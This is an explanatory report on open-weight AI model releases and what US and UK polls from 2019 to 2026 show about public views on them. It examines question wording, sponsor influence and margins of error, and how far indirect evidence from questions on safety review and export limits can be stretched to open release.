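# Public opinion and public consultation on releasing the weights of powerful AI models

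## What it means to release a model's weights, and how the public can be asked about it

An AI model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. When a developer publishes them, anyone can download, run and alter the model, which is then usually called an open-weight model. Companies, researchers and governments disagree about whether developers should release the weights of their most powerful models. The wider public's views are hard to measure, because most people have probably never had a reason to form an opinion about weights.

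### What changes when a developer publishes the weights

Weights are easiest to understand in a very small model. Suppose a program estimates the price of a flat by multiplying its floor area in square metres by 3,000 and adding 20,000. Those two numbers are its weights. The program set them during training by adjusting them until its estimates came close to the prices in a list of real sales. Anyone who has the weights can estimate the price of a flat without asking the program's maker, and can change 3,000 to 4,000 to suit a more expensive city.

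Large models work on the same principle, but with far more weights. Training on many examples sets the values of the weights, and these determine what the model produces from a given input, according to the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration's report *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026).

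A developer can also keep the weights and offer a hosted model, which people use through a website or by connecting their own software to the developer's servers. Kimi K3.1 Pro was at first available only this way. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, tried it through Moonshot's servers on 23 October 2026 and noted that its weights were not yet open. Moonshot AI promised in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* to release them by 4 November, and it met that date by putting them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Until then, Moonshot could cut off any user or switch the model off altogether. It can now do that only on its own servers.

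| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Who can run it | People the developer accepts as users | Anyone with enough hardware |
| Who can remove its safeguards | Mainly the developer, though users sometimes get round them | Anyone able to retrain it |
| Who can monitor its use | The developer | No one person or company |
| Who can withdraw or repair it | The developer, for all users at once | Nobody, once copies have spread |

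Safeguards here are the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. People usually remove them by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on a small set of new examples. NTIA points out that fine-tuning takes far less skill, money and computing power than training a model from scratch, and that the same technique can teach a model a new language or undo its refusals. Hosted models can be abused too, because users trick them with cleverly worded requests and some developers let customers fine-tune them remotely.

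Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in the second *International AI Safety Report* that a site such as Hugging Face can take down a released model. This stops many casual users, but determined ones find a copy elsewhere. The developer also cannot make anyone install a corrected version.

Who can run an open-weight model depends on its size. In *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, the Chinese technology reporter 问舟 (2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro's files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes when heavily compressed, which is too large for practically any single consumer graphics card. Other open-weight models are small enough for a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) notes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*. A survey question that says "anyone" can run the model therefore describes small models well, but for the largest models "anyone"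 means organisations with servers and people who can rent them.

### Open-weight is not the same as open-source

Newspapers, politicians and pollsters often call any model that people can download "open-source AI". Strictly, an open-source model must come with enough of its code, enough information about its training data, and the right to study, change and share the whole. Bengio and colleagues observe that most models called open-source do not qualify, because their developers publish the weights but withhold the training code and data. Licences matter too. Meta's Llama models come with restrictive conditions, and Kimi K3.1 Pro has its own licence, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* download page.

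A poll result about "open source" models cannot simply be treated as a result about "publishing the weights." Some respondents will know the term "open source" from ordinary software and like it. "Publishing the weights" has no such associations, and most respondents will need it explained.

### The case for release and the case against

Supporters of open release argue first that it widens access. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, as Bengio and colleagues report, so most of the world can build on such models only if somebody shares one. With the weights, a small team can adapt a model to a minority language or to medical note-taking, and a hospital can run it without sending patient data to another company. Outside researchers can examine the model for flaws and repeat each other's experiments. Release also spreads control of the market beyond a few large developers,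 which NTIA counts among its main benefits. Supporters want to avoid the dependence that Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar (2026) describe in *Selecting Language Models for Social Science*, where users who have built their work around one firm's hosted model may later have to pay more for the same access.

Opponents argue that anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards and use it for fraud, cyberattacks or weapons, with no developer monitoring that use. Bengio and colleagues add that attackers can study an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed ones. Opponents also point out that nobody can recall the weights. If testers discover a dangerous ability a month after release, the developer of a hosted model can block it that day, but copies of an open-weight model will remain in circulation with that ability. Another concern is that a long series of releases could add a lot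 of risk, even if each may add only a little to what existing models already pose.

### Who decides today

Normally the developer alone decides whether to release a model's weights. Moonshot chose both the release date and the safety standard for Kimi K3.1 Pro. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that the company removed hacking-related material from the training data because it did not want an open release to push the limits of cyberattack capability. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81 percent, compared with 90.5 percent for a similar version without the precautions, and the company judged this result good enough.

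In July 2026 the Trump administration considered banning or limiting open-weight models, according to Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, and the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against the idea. OpenAI and Google signed it late, and Anthropic, which has never released an open-weight model, did not sign. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reported in August that the guidelines that followed asked makers of the strongest closed US models to submit them voluntarily for testing before release, but exempted open models from US companies. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, noted in October that the administration had not published the framework, which left its coverage unclear.

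Hedlin points out that most of the capable open-weight models come from Chinese developers. Respondents to American or British polls have no direct influence over these companies, which further complicates connecting public opinion to release decisions.

### How capable open models are in late 2026

Open-weight models are close behind the best closed ones. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning author Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days. For each open-weight model, Raschka took its score on an index that combines many tests and found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached that score. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, and it had grown to 93 days by 3 December 2026 because no better open model had been released. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison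 leaves out models that companies have built but not released, so the gap to the most capable models may be longer.

Other measures give somewhat different gaps, all shorter than a year. The research group Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. The analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret ones. The difference may mean that some open models do better on material resembling their training data.

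The research firm SemiAnalysis averaged models' results on four tests, scaled so that the best model of the period scored 100. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a cheap hosted model from OpenAI, scored 75.7, while Llama 2 70B, Meta's 2023 open-weight model, scored 39.9. No open model closed the gap with GPT-3.5 Turbo until July 2024.

When the AI Policy Institute (AIPI), a US advocacy group, polled Americans on open release in 2023, the models that anyone could download were weak. Some respondents may have been picturing much stronger ones and might answer the same way today. But the 2023 results don't measure opinion about releasing a newer model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, so anyone who quotes them should give the poll's date.

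### Four ways of asking

A **poll** puts fixed questions to a sample of the population. Respondents get almost no information beforehand, usually a sentence or two within the question, and the result shows how many people would pick each answer to that wording at that time. On a subject as obscure as model weights, some of the answers will be non-attitudes, meaning opinions people make up on the spot because they were asked.

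How far a poll speaks for the population depends on how the pollster found the respondents. In a random sample every member of the population has a known chance of selection, and this is what makes the margin of error meaningful. If a share *p* of *n* randomly chosen people give an answer, then in 95 samples out of 100 the true share will lie within about

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

of the figure in the poll. For 1,000 people and an even split that comes to 3.1 percentage points. Halving it takes 4,000 people. Subgroups do worse: among 250 young adults in the same poll the margin is 6.2 points, so a difference of five points between young and old may be nothing but luck. The margin covers only the luck of the draw. A loaded question asked of a million people is still a loaded question.

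Many polls on AI instead use opt-in panels of people who signed up to take online surveys, often for a small payment. The pollster weights their answers so that the sample matches the population on traits such as age, sex and education. This often works fairly well, but it corrects only for the traits the pollster weights by. If people who join online panels are more comfortable with technology than others of their age and education, their answers about AI will reflect that, and the weighting will not reveal it. The margin of error for such a poll rests on the assumption that no such bias remains. Random samples have a milder form of the same problem, because many of the people selected never reply.

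In a **deliberative exercise**, participants learn about an issue before organisers count their answers. Typically, a few dozen to a few hundred people read briefings, question experts who disagree, and discuss the issue in small groups. In the best-known kind, a citizens' assembly, organisers choose members by lot so that they resemble the population, and the members write recommendations. The result shows what a cross-section of the public concludes, and why, once it understands the question, but not what the public thinks now. The groups are also small (with 50 members, the margin of error would be about 14 percentage points even if everyone invited had come), and the result depends heavily on who wrote the briefing.

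In an **open consultation**, a government or company publishes a set of questions that anyone may answer. Those who reply have mostly made up their minds, and many are companies, trade bodies, academics and campaigners. The only information they are given is in the notice, and they supply the rest themselves. A consultation is therefore good for collecting arguments and technical facts, but it can't measure how widely a view is held. For example, the 332 comments that NTIA received in 2024 can't be used to estimate what share of Americans favours open weights.

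**Developer outreach** is anything a company does to hear from outsiders before it releases a model's weights, such as interviewing customers, holding workshops with researchers or surveying users. The company picks the participants and decides what to tell them, which can include details of an unreleased model that no pollster could give. Outreach can reveal objections and uses that the company had missed. The participants may not resemble the public, however, and outsiders cannot tell whether they do unless the company publishes whom it asked, what it told them and what they answered.

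### How much influence the public has

None of these methods guarantees that the answers will influence the decision. The public can be involved at three levels. At the lowest, the decision-maker *informs* people, as Moonshot did when it announced a release date. At the second, it *consults* them, which means asking before it decides and being able to change course in response. At the third, it gives them *a share in the decision*. For example, a developer might promise in advance to withhold the weights if a citizens' assembly opposes release, or a public body that includes ordinary people might vote on the release.

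A poll that a newspaper or campaign group commissions does not count as any of the steps until somebody with power over a release takes it into account. Timing matters more here than in most policy areas. A government can repeal a tax that proves unpopular, but a developer that asks the public about a model after publishing its weights can apply the answer only to its next model.

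## What polls found when they asked directly about open release

The clearest figures on open release come from a poll of US voters that YouGov conducted for AIPI between 2 and 6 September 2023. Of these voters, 47 percent opposed open sourcing powerful AI models and 23 percent supported it. Two AIPI polls from the summer of 2024 also touched on the subject, but their published results are much less detailed. All three polls come from AIPI, which campaigns for a more cautious approach to AI.

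### The poll of September 2023

The AI Policy Institute (AIPI) announced the results on 13 September in a press release, *Poll Shows Voters Oppose Open Sourcing AI Models*. YouGov surveyed 1,118 voters online and in English. AIPI summarises the question as one about "open sourcing powerful AI models" but does not print it in the release, instead referring readers to the toplines, the document in which a pollster lists every question with its answers. Any argument based on the 47 percent figure needs the exact wording, because a word like "powerful" may make people think of danger before they think about openness. If the question included that word, it probably reduced support for open release somewhat.

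AIPI says it simplified the question "at a slight cost of technical precision" because it expected that most respondents would not know what weights are.

Whether simplifying the question mattered much depends on its wording. If it described a model that anyone may download and alter, respondents were judging something close to the release of weights. If it referred to source code, they may have been judging something else, because a developer can publish the code that runs a model without releasing the weights.

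### How large the lead is

About 30 percent of the sample, some 335 people, took neither side. AIPI does not report how many of them were unsure and how many were neutral.

The AIPI poll supports the claim that twice as many voters opposed open sourcing as supported it, but not that most voters opposed it. It found 47 percent opposed, with a margin of error of 3.2 points, which puts the true figure between about 44 and 50 percent. The people who took no side could not easily have reversed the result, because supporters would have needed nine in ten of them, or 27 of the remaining 30 points, to draw level.

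The printed margin applies to one percentage at a time. A lead is the difference between two percentages, and it has a larger margin, because an unlucky draw with too many opponents tends to have too few supporters as well. If a share *a* of *n* randomly chosen people oppose something and a share *b* support it, the margin on the lead is

1.96 × √((*a* + *b* − (*a* − *b*)²)/*n*)

With *a* = 0.47, *b* = 0.23 and *n* = 1,118, this comes to 4.7 points. That is slightly too small. A simple random sample of 1,118 people would have a margin of 2.9 points on a single percentage, and AIPI states 3.2, presumably because weighting makes some respondents count for more than others. A margin of 3.2 points is what a random sample of about 940 people would have. Putting 940 into the formula gives 5.1 points, so the lead of 24 points could be anything from about 19 to 29. (Some people simply double the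 printed margin to get the margin on a lead. That works when nearly everyone takes a side and the sides are close, but here it would give 6.4 points, which is too much.)

All of this assumes that YouGov's opt-in panel behaves like a random sample. Panel bias could explain the whole lead only if the true figures were something like 35 percent on each side, with the poll overstating opposition and understating support by 12 points each. That would be a very large error, but a smaller one could easily have turned a true lead of 15 points into the published 24.

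### The polls of June and July 2024

AIPI polled 1,040 Americans on the subject again in late June 2024, with a stated margin of error of 3.4 points. It shared the results with TIME, which reported that voters "may be broadly skeptical" of open-source AI. The article gives neither the question nor a percentage. It also describes open-source AI as the release of a model's source code rather than its weights, a confusion that a simplified poll question might also cause.

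The most relevant figure in TIME's report is about caution in general, not open release. Three-quarters of Democrats and the same share of Republicans preferred "taking a careful controlled approach" to moving as fast as possible to be the first country with extremely powerful AI. The careful option included preventing the release of tools that terrorists and foreign adversaries could use against the US. Some people who chose it may have been thinking of downloadable models, but others may have been thinking of the speed of development, or only of terrorists.

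In July AIPI polled nearly 1,000 people online about an argument for openness that was then new in national politics. JD Vance, Donald Trump's newly chosen running mate, had argued that open-source AI would protect free speech and remedy political bias in AI models. AIPI gave the results to Politico's technology newsletter, and the 24 July issue, *What voters want on AI from Trump* (Robertson, 2024), described two relevant questions.

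One poll question asked respondents to choose between well-secured models that would help hold off Chinese rivals and less secure models that might be better for free speech. Respondents favored keeping advanced AI from China by 43 points. With about 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that lead is at most 6 points, so chance does not explain it. Robertson concluded that few people agree with the free-speech case for open source.

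That conclusion is stronger than the question supports. Respondents were choosing between two packages, and the open-release package included weaker security. Supporters of open release often deny that open models are less secure, and respondents who held that view had no answer to pick. The result also depended heavily on the alternative offered. Respondents chose concern about China over free speech by a wide margin, but when AIPI asked the same people whether Trump should put keeping ahead of China or keeping Americans safe from AI first, they chose safety by 15 points.

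The other question was about political bias. Robertson reports that only 31 percent agreed with Vance that open source is the solution, apparently meaning 31 percent of Trump voters, since the surrounding sentences are about them. Robertson does not give the share who disagreed, so it is unclear whether more of them disagreed with Vance than agreed. If 30 percent were unsure, as Trump voters were about easing rules on power generation for AI, then 39 percent disagreed, more than agreed. If 45 percent were unsure, only 24 percent disagreed.

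The table lists the three polls, all sponsored by AIPI. None of the published accounts includes the full wording of a question, so the third column gives each account's description of the question.

| Dates | Sample | Question as described | Result | Unsure or neither | Account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–6 September 2023 | 1,118 US voters, online (YouGov) | Support or oppose open sourcing powerful AI models | 47% oppose, 23% support | About 30%, not broken down | AI Policy Institute |
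| Late June 2024 | 1,040 Americans | A question on open-source AI, not described further | "May be broadly skeptical"; no figure | Not given | TIME |
| Mid-July 2024 | Nearly 1,000 people, online | More secure models that protect against China, or less secure ones that might protect free speech | First option ahead by 43 points | Not given | Robertson |
| Mid-July 2024 | Same poll, apparently Trump voters only | Whether open source is the solution to political bias in AI | 31% agree | Not given | Robertson |

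Brief searches of the web, news and research papers in December 2026 found no poll question from 2025 or 2026 directly about open release. They included a search for polls by the American Edge Project, an advocacy group with technology-industry backing. They did not cover polls outside the US or surveys by Meta, Mozilla or the Linux Foundation, which have all promoted open models, so a direct question may well exist among those.

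### Questions that sound direct but are not

In July 2023 the pollster Ipsos asked 1,000 Americans whether they supported AI companies investing in security "to protect model weights, the most important part of an AI system". Respondents supported it by 72 percent to 16. The question appears in *Surveys of US public opinion on AI* (2022), a list of 45 surveys that the research group AI Impacts updated until January 2024.

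The question was about theft and leaks, so the result does not show that the public wants companies to keep weights secret. A person can want a company to guard its weights from thieves and also want it to be free to publish them. Respondents also approved of everything else Ipsos listed. Eight commitments by AI companies, from safety testing to tackling society's biggest challenges, drew between 64 and 77 percent support. Support for protecting weights fell in the middle of that range, which suggests that people were endorsing responsible-sounding behaviour in general.

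Later surveys have mostly covered other topics. AIPI's January 2025 poll mentioned open-source models only as one of several objections to export controls. In November 2026, *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* compared 76 people who work on AI with 212 members of the public. Its questions included whether companies may train on public data without consent and whether AI can be creative. The consent question concerns the data used to train a model, so it doesn't measure views on who should be able to download one.

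### How a sponsor can tilt the record

AIPI said openly in its 2023 press release that it would advocate policies that "impose guardrails and oversight on AI". An advocacy group can run an honest poll, and YouGov is an established pollster, but a sponsor chooses the questions, the description of the subject, the alternatives offered and the headline. These choices can shift the overall picture even when every number is reported accurately. Readers may not notice that the sponsor has an interest. Robertson's newsletter, for example, called AIPI the "Artificial Intelligence Polling Institute", which sounds like a neutral research firm.

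The sponsor's description matters most when respondents know little about the subject. For its *New Poll* of November 2023, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) asked voters about effective accelerationism, a movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible. AIPI reported that voters viewed the movement unfavorably "when informed about the principles". Most of them had probably never heard of it, so they had little besides AIPI's summary on which to base an opinion. Respondents asked about open release are in much the same position.

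The choice of alternatives can matter just as much. In the AI Policy Institute's *AIPI Toplines* (2025), the full results of its January 2025 poll, the same 1,228 respondents compared three approaches to regulation, two at a time:

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on larger AI systems, or no regulation | 48% | 18% | 34% |
| Ban on larger AI systems, or safety mandates | 20% | 58% | 22% |
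| No regulation, or safety mandates | 7% | 73% | 20% |

Support for a ban on larger systems fell from 48 percent to 20 percent once respondents could choose safety mandates instead. To its credit, AIPI asked and published all three questions, when asking only the first could have produced a headline about a ban. On open release, it reported only a choice between support and opposition, so nobody knows how many of the 47 percent would have accepted a middle course, such as release after independent safety testing.

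AIPI's results agree only partly with other pollsters'. According to the AI Impacts list, AIPI found in July 2023 that 72 percent of respondents wanted to slow AI development and 12 percent wanted to speed it up. In March 2023, the consultancy Public First had found 33 percent for slowing down and 11 percent for speeding up, but it also offered the option of continuing at about the same pace, which 39 percent chose.

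AIPI found less support for a pause in AI research than YouGov's own polls did. AI Impacts' *US public opinion on AI, September 2023* (2023) reports that 49 percent supported "a legally enforced pause" in AIPI's poll, while 56 percent or more supported a six-month pause in YouGov's. The questions differ, since a legal ban on research is a stronger measure than a short break. AIPI's polls therefore don't always show the most support for caution, but this doesn't guarantee the same for its question on open source.

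Groups on the other side also choose their questions. The *National Tracking Poll* (2025) by TechNet, a technology industry association, surveyed 1,978 registered voters in November 2025. Its headline findings were that 75 percent wanted a single national policy on AI development and 69 percent worried about other countries moving faster. Both findings help an industry that wants to avoid fifty sets of state rules.

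A poll could be worded to favor open release. Microsoft (2026) published a letter in August that praised open-weight models for giving Americans "greater control over the technology they rely on". If a pollster asked people whether they want such control or would prefer to leave it to a few large companies, open release would probably win. That result would be no better a guide to public opinion than a poll that mentioned only terrorists.

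AIPI could not realistically have got its 24-point lead by asking the same question many times and publishing only the best result. If voters had really split evenly, at 35 percent each, samples like YouGov's would nearly always show a lead of 5 points or less in either direction, and no realistic number of repeats would have produced a 24-point lead by luck. If AIPI's record on open release is tilted, the tilt must come from the wording, the alternatives or the panel.

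The toplines would partly settle this, because readers could see the wording and check whether AIPI left other questions about openness out of the release. A stronger test is for people on opposing sides to run the poll together. AIPI has done this once, over SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of large AI models to follow safety protocols and undergo audits. *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports a survey that AIPI ran with an economist who opposed the bill. The first question told respondents that opponents feared the bill would concentrate power in the industry, "particularly by harming open-source AI". Two and a half times as many voters supported the bill as opposed it.

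This suggests that voters support regulation even when they hear the open-source objection. But the bill covered much more than open release, and a voter could back audits while wanting developers to stay free to publish weights. A joint poll on release itself would be more informative. AIPI and a company that favours open models could agree on the wording and promise to publish the result whatever it was. If the lead stayed near 24 points, AIPI's sponsorship would be much less reason to doubt the 2023 figure. If the lead disappeared, the way AIPI asked the question probably explains much of that figure, although three years of change in AI could also have shifted opinion. To separate the two effects, the pollster would have to use the 2023 wording with a random half of the new sample.

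### What researchers thought in 2019

Machine-learning researchers had answered a question about sharing models four years before AIPI asked voters. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues emailed 3,030 people who had published at two leading conferences, and 524 completed at least part of the survey in September and October 2019. The subject was topical because OpenAI was releasing GPT-2, an early text generator, in stages that year for fear of misuse.

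Each respondent rated how openly researchers should share three items from a list of seven, on a scale from 0 ("it doesn't matter") to 5 ("it must be shared every time"). A general description of methods averaged 4.81, code 3.74 and training data 3.54. The trained model had the lowest average, 3.46 from 143 responses, which is about halfway between "are encouraged to share" and "need a very strong reason not to share". Only 22 percent thought that researchers must share the trained model every time, with a margin of error of roughly 7 points, compared with 84 percent for the general description of methods.

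The questions in this survey and the 2023 poll are too different to show whether experts favour openness more than the public does. Zhang and colleagues asked how much researchers ought to share. The least demanding answers were that sharing doesn't matter or is entirely up to the researchers, so anyone who thought it wrong to publish a dangerous model had no suitable answer. The question also concerned research in general, at a time when most trained models could do little harm, whereas AIPI's summary refers to powerful models.

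In the same survey, 59 percent of researchers agreed that when work had some chance of adverse impact, institutions should seriously discuss the ethics before publication, which could lead them to withhold parts of it. A researcher could favour sharing most models and still want to withhold a few.

The researchers' views also varied by where they had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia averaged 4.04 on sharing trained models, compared with 3.16 for those who had studied in North America. The groups were small, 45 and 34 people, but the difference of 0.88 is well beyond its margin of error of about 0.46. Only 18 respondents had studied in China, and they averaged 3.67, so the Asian average can't be read as a Chinese view of open release.

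There is little evidence of how expert opinion has changed since then. Björkegren (2025), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, mentions a 2025 poll on the website YouCongress that asked AI experts whether to ban future open-source models that could help create weapons of mass destruction. The experts were split, but Björkegren does not report the percentages or the number of respondents.

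## What can be inferred from polls on safety review, exports and access

In 2023, an AIPI poll found 47 percent against open sourcing powerful models and 23 percent in favor. Pollsters have rarely asked Americans about open release since then, though they have asked many questions about AI policy. Anyone who wants newer evidence on open weights must infer it from answers on subjects such as safety testing or exports. These inferences depend on extra assumptions, most of which have little evidence behind them.

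### Support for safety review

Opponents of open release can cite the AI Policy Institute's *AI Toplines* (2026), which reports an online poll of 1,007 likely US voters on 10 and 11 June 2026, with a stated margin of error of 4.2 points. In the poll, 65 percent wanted the government to require a safety review of the most advanced models before companies release them to the public, 22 percent preferred to leave the review voluntary, and 14 percent were unsure. The parties differed little, with Democrats favoring required review by 70 to 19 percent and Republicans by 62 to 24 percent.

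AIPI asked the same people about oversight in eight ways. Support was lowest, at 59 percent, when they read that government testing might give officials too much influence over private companies and slow American AI development. It was highest, at 78 percent, when the only alternative was no regulation. AIPI concedes in its analysis of the poll, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), that the size of the majority depends on the question.

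Pollsters without AIPI's agenda have found the same caution. In September, the Quinnipiac University Poll asked American adults about independent safety standards for AI companies (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll from the same month by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. NORC recruits its panel by random selection, so the bias of an opt-in panel can't explain that result. In 2025, Gallup had asked about the trade-off between safety rules and speed (Vigers and Lall, *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security*).

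| Poll | Respondents | Choice offered | More cautious answer | Less cautious answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIPI, June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Required or voluntary government review before release | 65% | 22% |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | US adults | Support or oppose independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | 9% |
| AP-NORC, September 2026 | 2,140 US adults | Whether AI is developing too quickly or too slowly | 64% | 8% |
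| Gallup, 2025 | US adults | Keep rules on safety and data security, or develop AI as fast as possible | 80% | 9% |

These four polls are strong evidence that most Americans want more caution about AI, but no pollster in the table mentioned open models. Vigers and Lall note that Gallup did not ask which safety rules people wanted to keep.

### From reviewing models to withholding weights

Someone who cites the 65 percent as evidence that the public wants to restrict open weights is assuming three things:

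1. Respondents count publishing the weights as a release.
2. Some open-weight models would fail the review.
3. Respondents would want the developer to withhold the weights of a model that failed.

Nobody has tested whether respondents count publishing the weights as a release, though that is the natural reading, since anyone can then download the model. Developers often release the same model twice, first as a hosted model and then as weights, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. A respondent who knows AI only as a chatbot might take the first date as the release and assume that one review covers whatever comes later. But if reviewers tested only the hosted version, they would be testing it with safeguards that anyone with the weights can remove. AIPI also limited its question to "the most advanced AI models", and a respondent who knows that open models trail the best closed ones by some months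 might not think of open models at all.

Polls can't show whether some open-weight models would fail a review, because that depends on the models and on how strict the reviewers are. One hint that some might is that Moonshot removed hacking material from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which suggests that the company considered a version with those skills unfit for open release. But Moonshot ran the test itself and set its own standard. The US guidelines of August 2026 exempt American open models from pre-release testing, so they are unlikely to produce better evidence soon.

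The polls offer more evidence on public support for withholding a model that fails a safety review. In its June question, the AI Policy Institute (AIPI) did not specify what would happen if reviewers found a danger, but it had done so in a January 2025 poll for the AI news site Transformer. In that poll, 73 percent preferred safety mandates to no regulation. According to AIPI, the mandates would allow companies to release a model only after a government board certified that they had accounted for extreme risks, including bioweapons and cyberattacks. Transformer's *Americans overwhelmingly support AI safety mandates, new poll finds* accordingly described the result as support for approval before deployment.

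A large majority in the AIPI poll chose a system under which some models might never be released. But the review board was part of a package with safety measures and security standards, and respondents could not accept those and reject the board. AIPI also treated release as a yes-or-no decision, whereas a board reviewing an open-weight model could also allow a hosted version and forbid publication of the weights. Some respondents would surely prefer that to a full refusal, and others would think a hosted version with good safeguards was reason enough for releasing the weights too.

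Suppose, generously, that four in five of the 65 percent count publishing weights as release, and that four in five of those would want the weights of a failed model withheld. Then 42 percent of voters (0.65 × 0.8 × 0.8) would want weights withheld, and only for models that fail. Both fractions are invented, since nobody has measured either. Total opposition to open release could be higher than 42 percent, because some people who prefer voluntary review may dislike open release for other reasons.

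Opponents of open release can draw a more direct argument from AIPI's June poll, one that doesn't depend on a model failing a safety review. In the poll, 86 percent of likely voters agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed "off switch", and 6 percent disagreed. Nobody can switch off an open-weight model once copies have spread, so anyone who means the statement literally should oppose publishing the weights of the most powerful systems.

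I doubt that many respondents were thinking of copies of a model on strangers' computers. AIPI put the statement right after two others, about losing control of AI and about machines smarter than humans, which would make most people think of a system that resists its operators. People also tend to agree with statements pollsters give them.

A British survey avoided the second problem by making people choose between two positions. *UK Compass*, a 2026 report by the research groups Diffusion and CPS Insights, draws on a YouGov survey of 2,911 UK adults from November and December 2025. In that survey, 78 percent wanted the government to have powers to investigate, audit and halt risky AI systems, while 10 percent would trust leading companies to manage safety voluntarily. A government could use such powers to halt a hosted model, but not the copies of an open-weight one. The respondents had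 no reason to think about that difference, so the 78 percent, like the 86 percent, is evidence that people want something that conflicts with open release, but not that they would give up open release to get it.

### Support for export limits

In the same June poll, 64 percent of likely voters supported controls on sharing AI software and hardware with China, Russia and other adversaries, while 16 percent opposed them and 19 percent were unsure. Anyone in those countries can download published weights, so a voter who wants to keep American AI away from China has a reason to oppose open releases by American companies.

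AIPI didn't mention this connection, and "software and hardware" could easily have made respondents think of chip shipments and commercial sales. A week later, AIPI polled 1,023 likely voters about chips, and between 60 and 66 percent supported each of three bills on chip exports (AI Policy Institute, *Bipartisan Majorities Back Three AI Chip Security Bills, New AIPI Poll Finds*, 2026). Support for restricting chip exports is weak evidence of support for restricting weights. The government can limit chip exports without changing what Americans may buy, but it can't reliably keep weights from China if they are published for Americans.

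AIPI's January 2025 poll comes closer to the question of releasing weights. It asked whether the US should make it illegal to export powerful AI models to potential adversaries, and gave arguments on both sides. One argument against the ban was that export controls would be hard to enforce "without threatening open source AI models". Even so, 63 percent supported the ban, 15 percent opposed it and 23 percent did not know.

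The January result is the best indirect evidence on exports, because respondents had at least seen the words "open source" before they answered. It hardly differs from the 64 to 16 of June 2026, when AIPI did not mention open source. But comparing the two polls cannot show whether the objection made a difference, because too much else changed. The January question was about outlawing exports of models, while the June question was about limiting the sharing of software and hardware. The samples also differed, and the polls were 17 months apart. To isolate the effect of the objection, AIPI would have had to show it to a random half of one sample.

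The objection was also easy to miss. It came at the end of a paragraph that covered innovation, small companies and the cost of AI, and it presented harm to open models as a side effect of enforcement. AIPI did not explain what an open-source model is. A clearer version would have stated that publishing a model online makes it available in China, then asked whether the ban should cover that. Some supporters of the ban would probably have wanted an exception for public release, while others would have replied that such an exception makes the ban pointless.

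Even granting all this, the inference applies only to American models, since US export rules don't cover Chinese ones. A voter can consistently want American AI kept out of China and have no objection to an American company running the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

AIPI's questions about adversaries also don't establish a trend, because their wording changed. In January 2025, 52 percent put keeping powerful AI from America's enemies ahead of developers' freedom to innovate, and 27 percent put freedom first. In June 2026, the figures were 71 and 17 percent, but by then AIPI had added "maintaining America's strategic advantage" to the security option, which gave people another reason to choose it. Opinion may well have shifted toward security too, but these two questions can't show by how much.

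### Distrust, shared access and foreign dependence

Supporters of open release also have indirect evidence, which needs the same scrutiny. In the September Quinnipiac University Poll, 74 percent of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. It seems to follow that people would like more than a few executives to have control of powerful models.

People who distrust AI companies can also want them regulated. In the same poll, 74 percent expressed distrust and 86 percent favoured independent safety standards, so at least 60 percent of the sample must have done both. These people could still want open models. However, the developers of open-weight models are AI companies too, and someone who distrusts their leaders has little reason to trust them to judge whether a model is safe to publish.

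Quinnipiac also asked which worried respondents more, people using AI to harm humanity (52 percent) or AI agents acting on their own (33 percent). Misuse is the main argument against open weights, so this result slightly favors opponents of release. But the people respondents fear may include governments and AI companies, and open release is partly meant to counter their power.

Polls on shared access look more promising for supporters of releasing weights. In a 2026 survey by Fathom, a US nonprofit that works on AI governance, people had to choose between competing goals. Fathom's *AI Governance* reports that respondents preferred public AI infrastructure to private companies by 50% to 37%, and shared decision-making to leaving decisions to companies by 53% to 35%.

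Open weights are one way to share AI, but neither result is specifically about them. A government could build public infrastructure around a hosted model and still guard the weights as closely as a company does. Wanting a share in the decision does not show whether a person would favor release. It might even count against open release as it works today, because a single developer decides to publish and everyone else has to live with the result.

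People also don't seem to feel strongly about access. Fathom describes support for equitable access as "wide but shallow", since people agree with it in principle but rank it well below child safety and corporate accountability. AIPI's January 2025 poll suggests the same. When AIPI asked about mandatory cybersecurity standards without giving any arguments, 68 percent were in favour and 9 percent against. It then told the same people that critics thought such requirements would deter innovation and make it harder to give everyone access to AI. After hearing this, 64 percent sided with the supporters and 15 percent with the critics. The shift would probably have been bigger if people cared a great deal about losing access, although AIPI gave them the national security argument for the standards at the same time.

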